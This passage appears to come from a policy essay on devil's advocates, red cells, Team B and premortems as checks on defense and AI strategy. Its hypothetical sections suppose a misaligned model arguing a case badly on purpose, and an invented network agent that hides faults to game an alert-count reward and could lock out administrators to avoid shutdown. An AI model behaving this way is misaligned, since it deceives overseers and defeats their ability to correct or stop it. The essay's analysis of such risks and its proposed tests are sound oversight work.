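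The Catholic Church tried something similar when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. According to Nemeth, the Church had abolished the traditional devil's advocate in 1983, and it heard the case against her from Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called her a fraud. It decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that listening to him made the Church examine the evidence better, but she has no way to show it.

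### Why the majority can become more confident

Nemeth points out that nobody can persuade an assigned critic to change her position, because she is playing a role, so the rest of the group has little reason to engage seriously with her. It is easier for them to think of an answer to each of her arguments, and each answer gives them another reason to keep their original view.

The critic may not try very hard either. Sunstein and Hastie note in *Creating contrarian teams* that an advocate has done her job even if she lets the consensus refute her. She gains little by winning, and in a ministry she may have to work for the people she embarrassed. If she argues weakly, the group refutes a weak version of the objection and later remembers the objection itself as refuted.

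A group has good reason to be more confident when an advocate has searched hard for a flaw and found none, but its members feel much the same after a weak search. Nemeth's first experiment recorded what people thought, not how certain they were, so it supports this account only indirectly. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that a group's confidence helped to explain how one-sidedly it looked for information, which offers some further support.

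To make the role more serious, Sunstein and Hastie recommend giving critics clear incentives to find mistakes and assigning more than one, because a second critic makes the objection look less like one person's performance. It also helps if the advocate is someone nobody can ignore. President Kennedy gave the role to his brother Robert, the attorney general, during the Cuban missile crisis, apparently with excellent results.

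Nemeth herself makes an exception for the investment firm Finchwood Capital in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Once Finchwood's staff have decided to buy a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then must defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. The intelligence version, with its full written case, is more like Finchwood's memo than the few scripted on-screen comments in her experiments, so those experiments may underestimate it. But nobody seems to have compared Finchwood's decisions with those it would have made without the memos.

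### Tests with intelligence analysts

Evidence from working analysts is scarce. For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods in 2014. They found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured whether such techniques improved analysis. On devil's advocacy, the paper could cite only academic studies, some of which found that it raised confidence in the favored view.

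The few experiments found on other techniques suggest that results from students may not carry over to professional analysts. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation, a research company, tested a method in which analysts list all the plausible explanations and look for evidence against each. It reduced bias only among participants without a professional background in intelligence. In an earlier military study, structured testing of hypotheses made analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another.

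Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of finished intelligence papers. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes. This is encouraging, but analysts who choose such techniques may be more open-minded to begin with, and covering more outcomes does not necessarily make a paper more accurate.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can also play devil's advocate, without putting anyone's career at risk. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives instructions for a model that assists people choosing among applicants. The model must identify the applicant the group currently favors, pick a rival and make the rival's case in no more than 75 words, without inventing any facts. It must not reveal the type of intervention it is making. Hiding the role might stop people from dismissing the argument as an act,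 although they may dismiss it anyway if they know software wrote it.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), the people who benefited seem to have been real dissenters. A junior member of one group said afterwards that the model made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another junior member doubted that it was worth the effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway. The researchers call the effect on decisions subtle. They also hypothesize, but did not show, that moderate criticism could improve both decisions and morale while too much would exhaust the group. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) also examines how a model can help junior dissenters, either by offering counterarguments or by mediating.

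Researchers do not appear to have tried using a model as devil's advocate in a dispute about AI itself, where it would cause unusual problems. Suppose a ministry asks a model to argue that AI will not stay under control. The company that built the model has a commercial interest in the answer, and the company's training influences how the model describes its own reliability. A misaligned model might deliberately argue the case badly, and the group could easily conclude that the position itself was weak. Even an excellent case would be awkward, because the model would be following an instruction to argue that AI won't follow instructions, and someone in the group is bound to point this out.

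A safer approach would be to have models from several developers search the ministry's files for evidence against the consensus. Staff can check this evidence themselves. A person, not a model, would then decide what it shows and defend that view in the meeting.

### An invented example

In this invented case, a defense ministry is about to approve an estimate that AI will remain a tool that obeys its owner until 2030. The main evidence is an AI agent that has run the ministry's computer network for a year. The agent installs updates and closes suspicious accounts, and it has passed all 212 of its tests. The planners assume that the tests show how the agent will behave in service and that its operators can switch it off.

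The head of planning assigns a major to argue against the estimate, which she thinks is right. With four days and a security clearance, she reads the agent's manuals. According to one, switching off the agent requires an administrator's account. According to another, the agent can close any account, including an administrator's, so it could prevent its own shutdown. Different offices wrote the two manuals, and nobody had compared them.

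It is an excellent find. But when the planners reply that the agent has never closed an account by mistake and passed 212 tests, the major agrees that this is reassuring and sits down. The planners add a sentence about reviewing account permissions, and are now more confident than before that the rest of the estimate is sound.

A week later they hear from a university researcher who really believes the estimate is false. He has no clearance and has never seen the manuals, so he could not have found the problem with the accounts. He asks what the agent's developers rewarded in training. The planners tell him it was a low number of open security alerts. He replies that an agent can lower that number by repairing faults or by stopping them from setting off alerts, and that both kinds of agent would get full marks on tests that only count alerts. The agent in the coin experiment, which had learned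 to go right, posed the same problem.

When the planners mention the 212 tests again, he keeps arguing. He proposes a new test, in which engineers plant faults that are hard to repair and easy to hide, then watch from a separate computer. He also says in advance which result would make him less worried. But then he declares that no such agent can ever be safe, which his argument doesn't support, and two of the planners stop listening.

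The major's discovery seems minor if you trust the agent, and the researcher's argument seems academic if you think the operators can always switch it off. The head of planning has heard both and realizes that the ministry may have an agent that hides faults and can lock out the only people able to stop it. She orders the researcher's test, moves the off switch to a system the agent cannot reach, and withholds the estimate until the results come in.

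## Standing red cells in intelligence and defense

The head of planning in that example had to borrow a major for four days and then wait for a stranger to get in touch. A standing red cell would have given her full-time critics with security clearances and a right to be heard. Israel has had one since 1974, and the CIA has had one since 2001. Both have found it easier to raise objections than to get anyone to act on them.

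### How to build a cell

A red cell's charter can unintentionally exclude whole kinds of danger. ITPro's *French army will employ sci-fi writers to predict cyber threats* reports that France's defense innovation agency planned in 2019 to have novelists imagine themselves as state attackers and terrorist groups. Writers given those instructions will mostly come up with threats from states and terrorists. The CIA Red Cell has a broader remit, which the Belfer Center's seminar notice *CIA Red Cell* gives as "the full range of intelligence challenges". That could include a machine with no government behind it.

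The charter also determines whether the cell studies the enemy or its own side. In *Red Team*, a public Council on Foreign Relations discussion of his book, the researcher Micah Zenko describes a group at US Central Command that impersonated the Islamic State. Commanders found the group of little practical use, and Zenko thought its work was not much different from what they could read in *The Economist*. He thinks it is harder and more valuable for an organization to look for its own blind spots.

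A red cell without access to secrets can test only the logic of an estimate. Access lets it check whether the evidence supports the estimate, as the major did with her two manuals, but its findings then become secret too. Even the highest clearance may not be enough for questions about AI, because the records of how a model learned its goals belong to the company that trained it. A cell inside an intelligence agency might therefore know a lot about Chinese laboratories but very little about the software it uses.

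Opinions differ on how independent the cell should be of line analysts, the specialists who write the ordinary reports. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff favored independent experts in a 2016 doctrine note, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*. The Army War College would instead draw red teams from the organization's own officers, sergeants and civilians. Insiders know how the plan works and whom to call, but they also want to impress their colleagues and bosses. Zenko thinks this makes them bad at telling those colleagues that they are wrong.

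Critics who stay in a red cell for years learn which objections their readers enjoy, and the readers learn to predict those objections. Rotating staff after a year leaves less time for this, but the critics may soon be working for someone whose estimate they have just criticized. A cell could mix short postings with a few people near retirement, who have the least to lose.

If leaders choose a red cell's topics, the cell will rarely examine a question that has not occurred to them, but if the cell chooses, nobody may read the result. Zenko says that a provocative memo will go unread in the White House when officials there aren't worried about the problem, and that the CIA therefore tries to time Red Cell papers to the president's schedule and upcoming diplomacy. That is sensible, but it favors topics tied to scheduled events, such as a summit with China, over dangers with no set date, such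 as an AI system escaping control.

Even a well-run red team achieves little if its readers don't act on its findings, as happened at the US Federal Aviation Administration. From 1995 the agency had a red team of six or seven security experts who repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The team had a clear charter, good access and excellent evidence, but Zenko says the agency did little to make the airlines fix the weaknesses it reported.

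### Israel's devil's advocate

Israeli military intelligence set up its control department in 1974, on the recommendation of the committee that investigated the surprise attack of October 1973. The department checks and contradicts the assessments of other branches. The news magazine Al Majalla gives the department's nickname as *Ifha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true". The scholar Eyal Pascovich notes that such offices sometimes present their contrary view artificially, in an abstract reproduced in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*. Readers may not know whether the officer who wrote a memo believes its argument or was only assigned to make it.

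The office has been right about important things. In 2006 a Hezbollah missile hit an Israeli naval vessel off Lebanon and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such weapons. The devil's advocate had argued that reports showed Hezbollah did have them, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs.

The warnings from the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 are harder to judge. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which draws on a Channel 12 report, reports four warnings in the preceding weeks. The head of the unit sent notes to senior decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an annual strategic assessment session on the 26th, and again the next day at a debate before the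 head of military intelligence. Contrary to the accepted view that Hamas wanted quiet, he argued that it would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

This account comes from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, when he had good reason to remember being right. But his notes went to many people, who could have contradicted him. A bigger problem is that his prediction was vague. "Confrontation" could mean rockets or a clash at the border, and the newspaper's report doesn't mention a mass raid. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military's own probes found that the main failure was that nobody at any level considered that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. A general who fully believed the devil's advocate could still have prepared for rockets and left the fence much as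 it was. *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard* similarly concludes that Israel had no concrete warning of the attack.

Sergeant V, of Israel's signals intelligence unit, had a more specific warning than the devil's advocate. IDA, an American defense research institute, quotes an email the sergeant sent to senior officers in late September or early October, which said that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." There is no public sign that the sergeant, who knew the plan, ever shared information with the devil's advocate, who had the readers. An office like this might do more good by collecting authentic dissent from the lower ranks than by writing its own.

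It is also unclear how often the office raised false alarms. A unit ordered to contradict the consensus will usually have warned of something, so it will look prophetic after almost any disaster. Without a list of all the office's warnings, outsiders cannot tell whether four in three weeks was unusual.

The leaders who received the notes may have mattered more than the notes. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) attributes the surprise partly to the worldviews and political priorities of Israel's civilian leaders, which it says explain when they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. A red cell's charter cannot change those worldviews or priorities. At the Department of War, the secretary who would receive a red cell's warning about AI has already signed a strategy with the heading "Speed Wins".

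### Colby's proposal

The 1973 war also embarrassed the Americans. William Colby had been director of central intelligence for about a month when it began. That autumn he wrote to Henry Kissinger that analysis needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". His staff tried out devil's advocates at least three times, including on a paper about détente with the Soviet Union, and interviewed senior managers about making the role permanent.

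Their study, finished in November 1974, offered choices ranging from a single temporary challenger to an office as large as the one that oversaw the national estimates. A panel of "three or four very impressive and knowledgeable figures" fell in between. The staff had noticed that managers preferred the options least likely to change anything.

Richard Shryock, who led the staff's inquiries into past failures, wanted a challenger who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read all of the day's intelligence. George Carver, who supervised the national estimates, replied in a memo, "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. Another official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no grounds for believing.

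General Samuel Wilson sent Colby a compromise in February 1975. Under it, a senior officer would argue the other side of a paper, but normally only if the paper was unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if wrong. No known record shows that Colby acted on the proposal.

Wilson's criteria would suit AI very well. But his devil's advocate would have needed a paper to argue against, and the most important mistake about a new danger may be that nobody writes about it. When ODNI left loss of control out of its China chapter in March 2025, an advocate had no judgment on the subject to attack. A red cell that picks its own topics could have written the missing analysis.

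### Team B and the Soviet threat

Contrarians can also push a consensus further in the direction it was already going. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. CIA Director William Colby delayed the request. In 1976 his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts work from the same secret evidence as the agencies' analysts. The agencies' analysts became Team A.

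Two of the three B teams, on missile accuracy and air defenses, worked quietly and constructively. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied the much broader question of Soviet aims and concluded that the agencies had badly underestimated the Soviet Union's ambitions. Its report promptly leaked. Zenko says that hardliners in the Ford administration had pressed for the exercise because they disliked the CIA's conclusions. Team B was therefore independent of the agencies, but much less independent of the people who wanted a particular answer.

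Several of Team B's estimates proved too high. The team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. The team also worried about a Soviet system for detecting American submarines by means other than sound. When it found no evidence of one, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one without anyone noticing. A 1989 CIA review found that from 1974 to 1986 the agency itself had also overestimated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernize, so Team B had been raising estimates that were already too high.

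Pipes defended the exercise in *Commentary* magazine in 1986. He argued that his subject was how Soviet leaders thought, and that the CIA had misjudged this through mirror-imaging. Americans believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, so analysts assumed that the Soviets believed it too, although Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win one. Warsaw Pact plans that became public after the Cold War lend his argument some support, since they called for early and heavy use of nuclear weapons. But generals can plan for a war they dread, and researchers who interviewed former Soviet officers for a 1995 Pentagon study concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

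In 2005, after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, a presidential commission wanted contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome". It said these groups should not always take a harder line than everyone else, which it considered a flaw of Team B.

A Team B on AI is easy to imagine. Outsiders who think the agencies are complacent about China could demand access to the evidence, conclude that a secret Chinese AGI project is more advanced than anyone had supposed, and treat the lack of evidence for it as proof of good security. Although they would genuinely be challenging the agencies' estimate, they would not question the assumption that a rival state is the main danger, and would probably strengthen it.

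People who worry about misaligned AI can make the same mistake as the team did with the submarines. They can take a model's bad behavior as proof that it is misaligned, and its good behavior as a sign that it may be hiding its goals. But an engineer can move the coin and see where the agent goes, whereas analysts in 1976 could not order a Soviet admiral to repeat an exercise under other conditions. A contrarian team on AI should have to propose such a test, as the university researcher did.

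### The CIA Red Cell

The CIA set up a permanent red cell only after the September 11 attacks. Its founders deliberately left out terrorism experts and included just one Middle East specialist, according to an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria. The members included junior and senior CIA analysts, a case officer and an analyst from the National Security Agency. Paul Frandano, who helped run the cell for its first four years, recalled that CIA director George Tenet "charged us to piss off senior analysts". Zenko explains the choice of staff by the "tyranny of expertise", meaning that specialists know their subject in detail but are the least likely to see another way to frame it.

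The CIA's Red Cell wrote three-page memos with titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave", which speculated about what Osama bin Laden was thinking. Each memo carries a distinctive stamp so that nobody mistakes it for the agency's official view. The stamp gives the writers freedom but also makes the memos easier to dismiss. Richard Haass, interviewing Micah Zenko, suggested that a group marginalizes itself by calling itself a red team. Zenko conceded that people come to expect the Red Cell to think differently and grow used to it.

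Reviews from inside the CIA are mixed. Carmen Medina, a senior analyst, thought the early cell was "way too masculine and way too white" and therefore bound to miss perspectives from the developing world. Philip Mudd, then a senior official in the Counterterrorist Center, did not object to the memos but always asked, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" A Council on Foreign Relations teaching guide counts the Red Cell's analyses before the 2011 raid on bin Laden's compound among the successes of red teaming. Zenko says the cell has great appeal in the intelligence community, but that does not show its memos are accurate, and no public study compares them with later events.

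Mudd's question would be a good one to print at the top of any memo about AI. Readers are more likely to act on "Move the off switch to a system the agent cannot reach" than on "The network agent may have learned the wrong goal." But leaving out the experts is riskier with AI than it was with terrorism, because people with no technical training may get their ideas about AI from films. A cell full of engineers from AI companies, however, may share those companies' confidence in their own tests. A sensible cell would include both groups and have them write together.

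### France's science-fiction writers

The French have taken the principle of avoiding experts further than anyone else. In 2019 the armed forces ministry started Red Team Défense, a group of novelists, scriptwriters and illustrators who invented threats for the years 2030 to 2060. Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, who worked on the project, explain in *La Red Team Défense* (2022) that a ministry would want this because weapons take so long to design that it must plan far ahead, and forecasts are very often wrong. The newspaper The Connexion describes ten writers working alongside a "blue team" of ministry staff and a "purple team" that supplied technical expertise.

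They produced two public scenarios in each of four seasons, numbered 0 to 3. Université PSL, which recruited the writers, summarizes the season 1 pair in *Red Team Defense* and also describes season 2. The Ministère des Armées' *Menaces du futur* (2023) covers season 3. The table sorts the scenarios by the source of the danger.

| Season | Scenario | What happens | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
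| 0 | *P-Nation* and *Barbary Pirates 3.0* | A stateless nation of pirates attacks from the sea | Non-state group |
| 1 | *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold* | Most Europeans live in separate virtual realities, and a bioterrorist threat tips a flooded city into chaos | Non-state groups |
| 1 | *The Sublime Porte Reopens* | States with very fast missiles fight from behind networks of "hyperfortresses" | Rival state |
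| 2 | A rescue mission | Soldiers short of energy try to free scientists while rebels destroy their equipment | Non-state group |
| 2 | *An Ecosystem War* | Genetic engineering has uncontrollable effects and turns nature into deadly green zones | Human error |
| 3 | *The Rush to Space* | Competition for minerals on the Moon and asteroids leads to sabotage and then open conflict | Rival states and companies |
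| 3 | *Facing the Hydra* | Implants that give people instant skills turn civilians into an army | Non-state group |

AI is not the source of danger in any of these summaries. *An Ecosystem War* comes closest. In it, people alter living things for particular purposes, lose control of the results, and leave the army to manage a "green Chernobyl" that gets worse every day. This has the main features of an AI loss-of-control story, with genes in place of software: the danger has no leader to threaten or negotiate with, and nobody can switch it off. The writers could therefore imagine threats beyond the states and terrorists in their original brief, but they, or the officials who chose the themes, didn't apply the idea to machines in the work that the ministry published.

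Sangar (2025), in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, offers a less charitable explanation for the kind of stories that emerged, arguing that the project casts the armed forces as the only institution able to save a country whose civilians have failed. In *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*, for example, the virtual communities leave civilian authorities powerless until the army dismantles those communities. This is weaker evidence than Sangar suggests, because stories about a defense ministry's future would include soldiers anyway. But if he is right, a story in which the army lost control of an AI it had deployed would have been unwelcome.

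The French press covered the scenarios widely, and a book of the first season became a bestseller. A research note from CDEC (2022), the army's doctrine center, used the scenarios' virtual communities as the starting point for a discussion of intelligence work in such places. The army thus found more use for the scenarios than Mudd could find for a Red Cell memo.

The ministry has since replaced the writers with RADAR, which it launched at a one-day event in November 2024. The Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024) describes students, executives, engineers and people from the arts working through a ready-made crisis called "France Fiction 2034". RADAR involves many more people but gives them less freedom, because the organizers supply the danger and the participants look for weaknesses and solutions. If an AI had escaped in that scenario, the organizers would have written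 the escape into the exercise.

Five students in Paris have also used the French method, following the Red Team's model to write a scenario about an AI that runs logistics (D'Ailhaud de Brisis, Bœuf et al., 2025). They were not working for the ministry, so the scenario is not an official one, but it took only a school year to write and required no security clearance.

### The rest of the public record on AI

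Other official contrarians have published methods but no AI scenarios. The British *Red Teaming Handbook* and NATO's 2017 *Alternative Analysis Handbook* teach staff how to attack a plan and let them choose which one. An officer could use either handbook to question whether AI will stay obedient, but neither includes that question. Sangar mentions that Britain's defense laboratory has published speculative stories about future security, much as the French did, but the stories are about technology and the laboratory is not a red cell.

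The closest thing to a public Red Cell memo on AI comes from a think tank, the Stimson Center. Its project *The Red Cell*, named after and inspired by the CIA's, publishes memos that question prevailing beliefs about American foreign policy. *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, one of these memos, proposes that people and AI together examine draft technology policies for loopholes before adversaries exploit them. It treats rival states and non-state groups as the danger and AI as a helpful, obedient tool. These are two of the most common assumptions in defense thinking, although the series is avowedly contrarian.

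No memo on AI from the CIA Red Cell or the Israeli office seems to be public. But the CIA as a whole was worrying about Soviet advances in "artificial-intelligence" as early as 1964, according to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026).

### Why secrecy makes silence hard to interpret

The Red Cell may have written about AI without outsiders knowing, because only a handful of titles from its whole history are public. Its paper on persuading Saddam Hussein to go into exile is dated 13 March 2003 and numbered 107. If the numbering started at one, the cell had produced about six papers a month in its first eighteen months. The CIA released that paper in 2018, and after the same delay a 2026 memo on AI would become public in 2041.

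The few known memos are not a random sample either. WikiLeaks published two from 2010, one about keeping up European support for the war in Afghanistan and another about what would happen if foreigners saw the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". Leakers choose what they think will embarrass somebody. People who file records requests have to describe what they want, which is much easier once they know it exists. Van B., in *CIA Red Cell memorandum*, could ask for the terrorism paper by subject and date, but someone asking for a memo on misaligned AI would have to guess at both. Even the Red Cell's seminar at Harvard was off the record.

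The lack of public memos on AI is only weak evidence that the cell has written none, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that any given memo has a 5 percent chance of becoming public within a few years, and that the cell is equally likely to have written three memos on AI or none. If it wrote three, the chance that all are still secret is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. Finding none should therefore lower the estimated probability that the three memos exist from 50 percent to about 46 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but the conclusion holds for any agency that keeps nearly everything secret.

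France's silence is more informative, since the ministry wanted an audience and published whole scenarios. If its writers had come up with a good story about a runaway AI, the ministry could have published it with the others. But the ministry says that part of their work is strictly confidential, and it would keep a weakness in French military software in that part. The public scenarios may leave out AI because nobody thought of it, or because what the writers came up with was too detailed to publish.

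## Premortems on AI strategy

In a premortem, planners criticize their own plan, whereas red cells and devil's advocates criticize other people's. The leader tells the planners to assume the plan has failed, so nobody seems disloyal for explaining why. Experiments suggest that this makes people less sure of a plan and helps them think of more ways it could go wrong, though whether they think of the right ones depends a good deal on who takes part.

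### Klein's four steps

A premortem begins after the team has heard the plan but before anyone carries it out. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and the team has to explain why. If she had only asked whether the plan had any problems, they could have said no. McDermott (2023), writing on a Mitre Corporation blog, recalls a class in which the psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the premortem, handed out an agenda and asked for comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but, like everyone else, said nothing, and the silence turned out to be part of the lesson.

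Everyone then spends a few minutes silently and separately writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein particularly wants the reasons that people are normally too polite to mention. In a premortem at one very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded after the chief executive retired. Writing separately also stops the first speaker from choosing the topic for everyone else.

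Next, each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going around the room until it has recorded every reason. Taking turns prevents a confident talker from dominating the meeting. In a session about new software for planning air campaigns, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on certain laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers had already written a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

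Finally, the project manager reviews the list after the session for ways to strengthen the plan. This step justifies the other three, and it is the easiest to do badly, because it leaves the decision to someone who probably wants the project to go ahead. Klein expects a later benefit too, since the team may recognize early signs of trouble they have already imagined.

### The 30 percent claim

Klein's article supports the technique with a single experiment, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. He writes that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. *The premortem*, a chapter of an online book, reports the more modest finding that people who imagined an event had definitely happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined it might happen.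 Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons.

A planner who would normally think of ten reasons might therefore think of thirteen. The extra three could be excellent, or they could be generic risks such as bad weather, a strike or a flu outbreak. People have also exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. A medical paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, credits the 1989 experiment with a 30 percent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, rather than in the number of reasons people gave for an outcome.

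### Later experiments

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010. *The premortem* describes how 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had already failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

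Losing confidence is useful only if you had too much of it, and nobody could check whether the students did, because the lockdown was hypothetical. Their confidence may have recovered because they repaired the plan, or they may only have felt reassured by having an answer to every objection, as groups facing a devil's advocate sometimes do. One of the three researchers had also invented the technique.

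Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students considering a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. Students who imagined complete failure lost more confidence than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task, and the effect was large (d = 0.81). In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence fell by similar amounts whether people did the premortem alone or in a group, though a study that small could easily miss a real difference.

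The best evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, because they judged the risks that teams identified as well as counting them. They randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo that exploded on contact, by adding a fuse that would set it off near its target. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which problems its planners had not foreseen.

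A panel of senior faculty scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. *The premortem* reports that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, suggested better changes, and identified more of the surprises that arose in the real project. But the 101 participants made up only about twenty teams. The abstract of Gallop's thesis on the experiment, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it was not superior in all of them. A team's answers are also much easier to grade for an old torpedo than for a national AI strategy, because the strategy's unpleasant surprises have not happened yet.

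Teams that identify a problem in a premortem may still not fix it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with a total of 68 members, who did premortems early in a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of their main worries was that their games were too complex, yet surprisingly few teams simplified them. A defense ministry could likewise agree that it is fielding AI too fast, but respond by adding a training course and leaving the schedule unchanged.

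Practitioners are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, reviewed 39 premortems conducted over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility, and reported that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. The premortems dealt with real, funded projects, but the reviewers were hardly neutral, since they had singled out the technique as a best practice.

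### Blaming the rival

A premortem may also lead people to focus on the wrong kind of cause. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, as in the other experiments, but also more likely to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, especially compared with people who had imagined success. It did not make them more likely to act to improve their results.

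For a defense ministry, the most obvious factor outside its control is the rival. When the leader of a premortem announces that the AI strategy has failed, a participant can write "China got there first" without anyone in the room having to feel responsible. China might in fact get there first, and findings from fantasy football may not apply to national strategy. Still, a premortem could strengthen the framing of AI as a rivalry between states, even if everyone takes part honestly.

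A team can partly guard against this by tracing each cause back to a decision that the planners control. For example, a team might imagine that China got there first because it stole an American model. The theft was possible because the developer kept the model on a poorly guarded server, and the server was poorly guarded because the ministry had waived a security review to save six weeks, a decision the team can do something about.

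### Premortems at the Pentagon

*Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) is a rare public account of the technique's use in US national security. Jim Miller led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon's leadership from 2002 to 2007, and learned about premortems from Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. The team and its sponsors learned something new from every premortem in a couple dozen concept reviews. Miller and Rosenblum have also used premortems on whole defense strategies. They do not say what anyone learned, so the lessons could have been fatal flaws or minor details.

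Miller and Rosenblum performed a premortem on the premortem itself and found three ways it could fail in government. Internal opponents of a strategy could take the list of problems to the secretary of defense and announce that participants had found a dozen major ones within an hour. News of the session could reach the press or Congress and reduce support for the strategy. Participants could also use the exercise to weaken the plan, or delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. They point out that a plan with very little risk may also have very little upside.

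Their solution is to hold premortems quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. That protects the plan, but nobody can later check whether it failed for a reason someone had named. The Pentagon could run hundreds of premortems this way and never find out whether they work. Members of a trusted group are also likely to have similar careers and similar blind spots. One compromise would be to write down the predicted reasons for failure, seal the list, and open it on a fixed date, after the strategy has either worked or failed.

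### Stress tests of AI strategy

*Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends premortems to work out what could go badly wrong with AI, and compares them to the wargames that American intelligence and defense agencies already run. No government seems to have published a premortem on its AI strategy, as you would expect if officials follow Miller and Rosenblum's advice. The nearest public equivalents are essays and reports whose authors imagine how a strategy might fail.

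Chorev and Predd (2025) begin *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, which RAND reposted from *Foreign Affairs*, by observing that leaders rarely choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 upset George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Officials could see many of the underlying trends beforehand but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends might take.

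Chorev and Predd argue that nobody knows how AI will develop, so leaders should prepare now to change their plans, whether or not they expect much from the technology. Despite the title, they don't argue that the worst is likely. Their opening mentions job losses, an engineered pandemic and the race between American and Chinese companies. Unlike a premortem team, which has to explain how the disaster came about, Chorev and Predd are mainly interested in being ready for it. RAND's exercises have a similar emphasis, since they present players with an acute crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

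Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, look for hidden assumptions in American AI strategy. People who want America to concentrate on the most advanced AI assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy. People who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds and, according to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, want officials to test their policies against the more dangerous ones. But they want a strategy that secures America's advantage in all eight, and the only harms they mention from a wrong assumption are wasted resources and perhaps the loss of the American lead. Their method is a thorough test of strategies for keeping that lead, but it is less useful for deciding whether to compete for it.

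Four other works cover a wider range of failures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a hypothetical project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists dangers that would require cooperation between countries. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) is an essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), describes possible futures in which AI accidents are common.

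| Source | Failures involving rivals | Failures involving the AI itself | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | America loses its lead, cannot turn it into a decisive advantage, or ends up at war | Misaligned systems escape control | Terrorists obtain the technology, hardware or software hits a limit, or someone seizes power at home |
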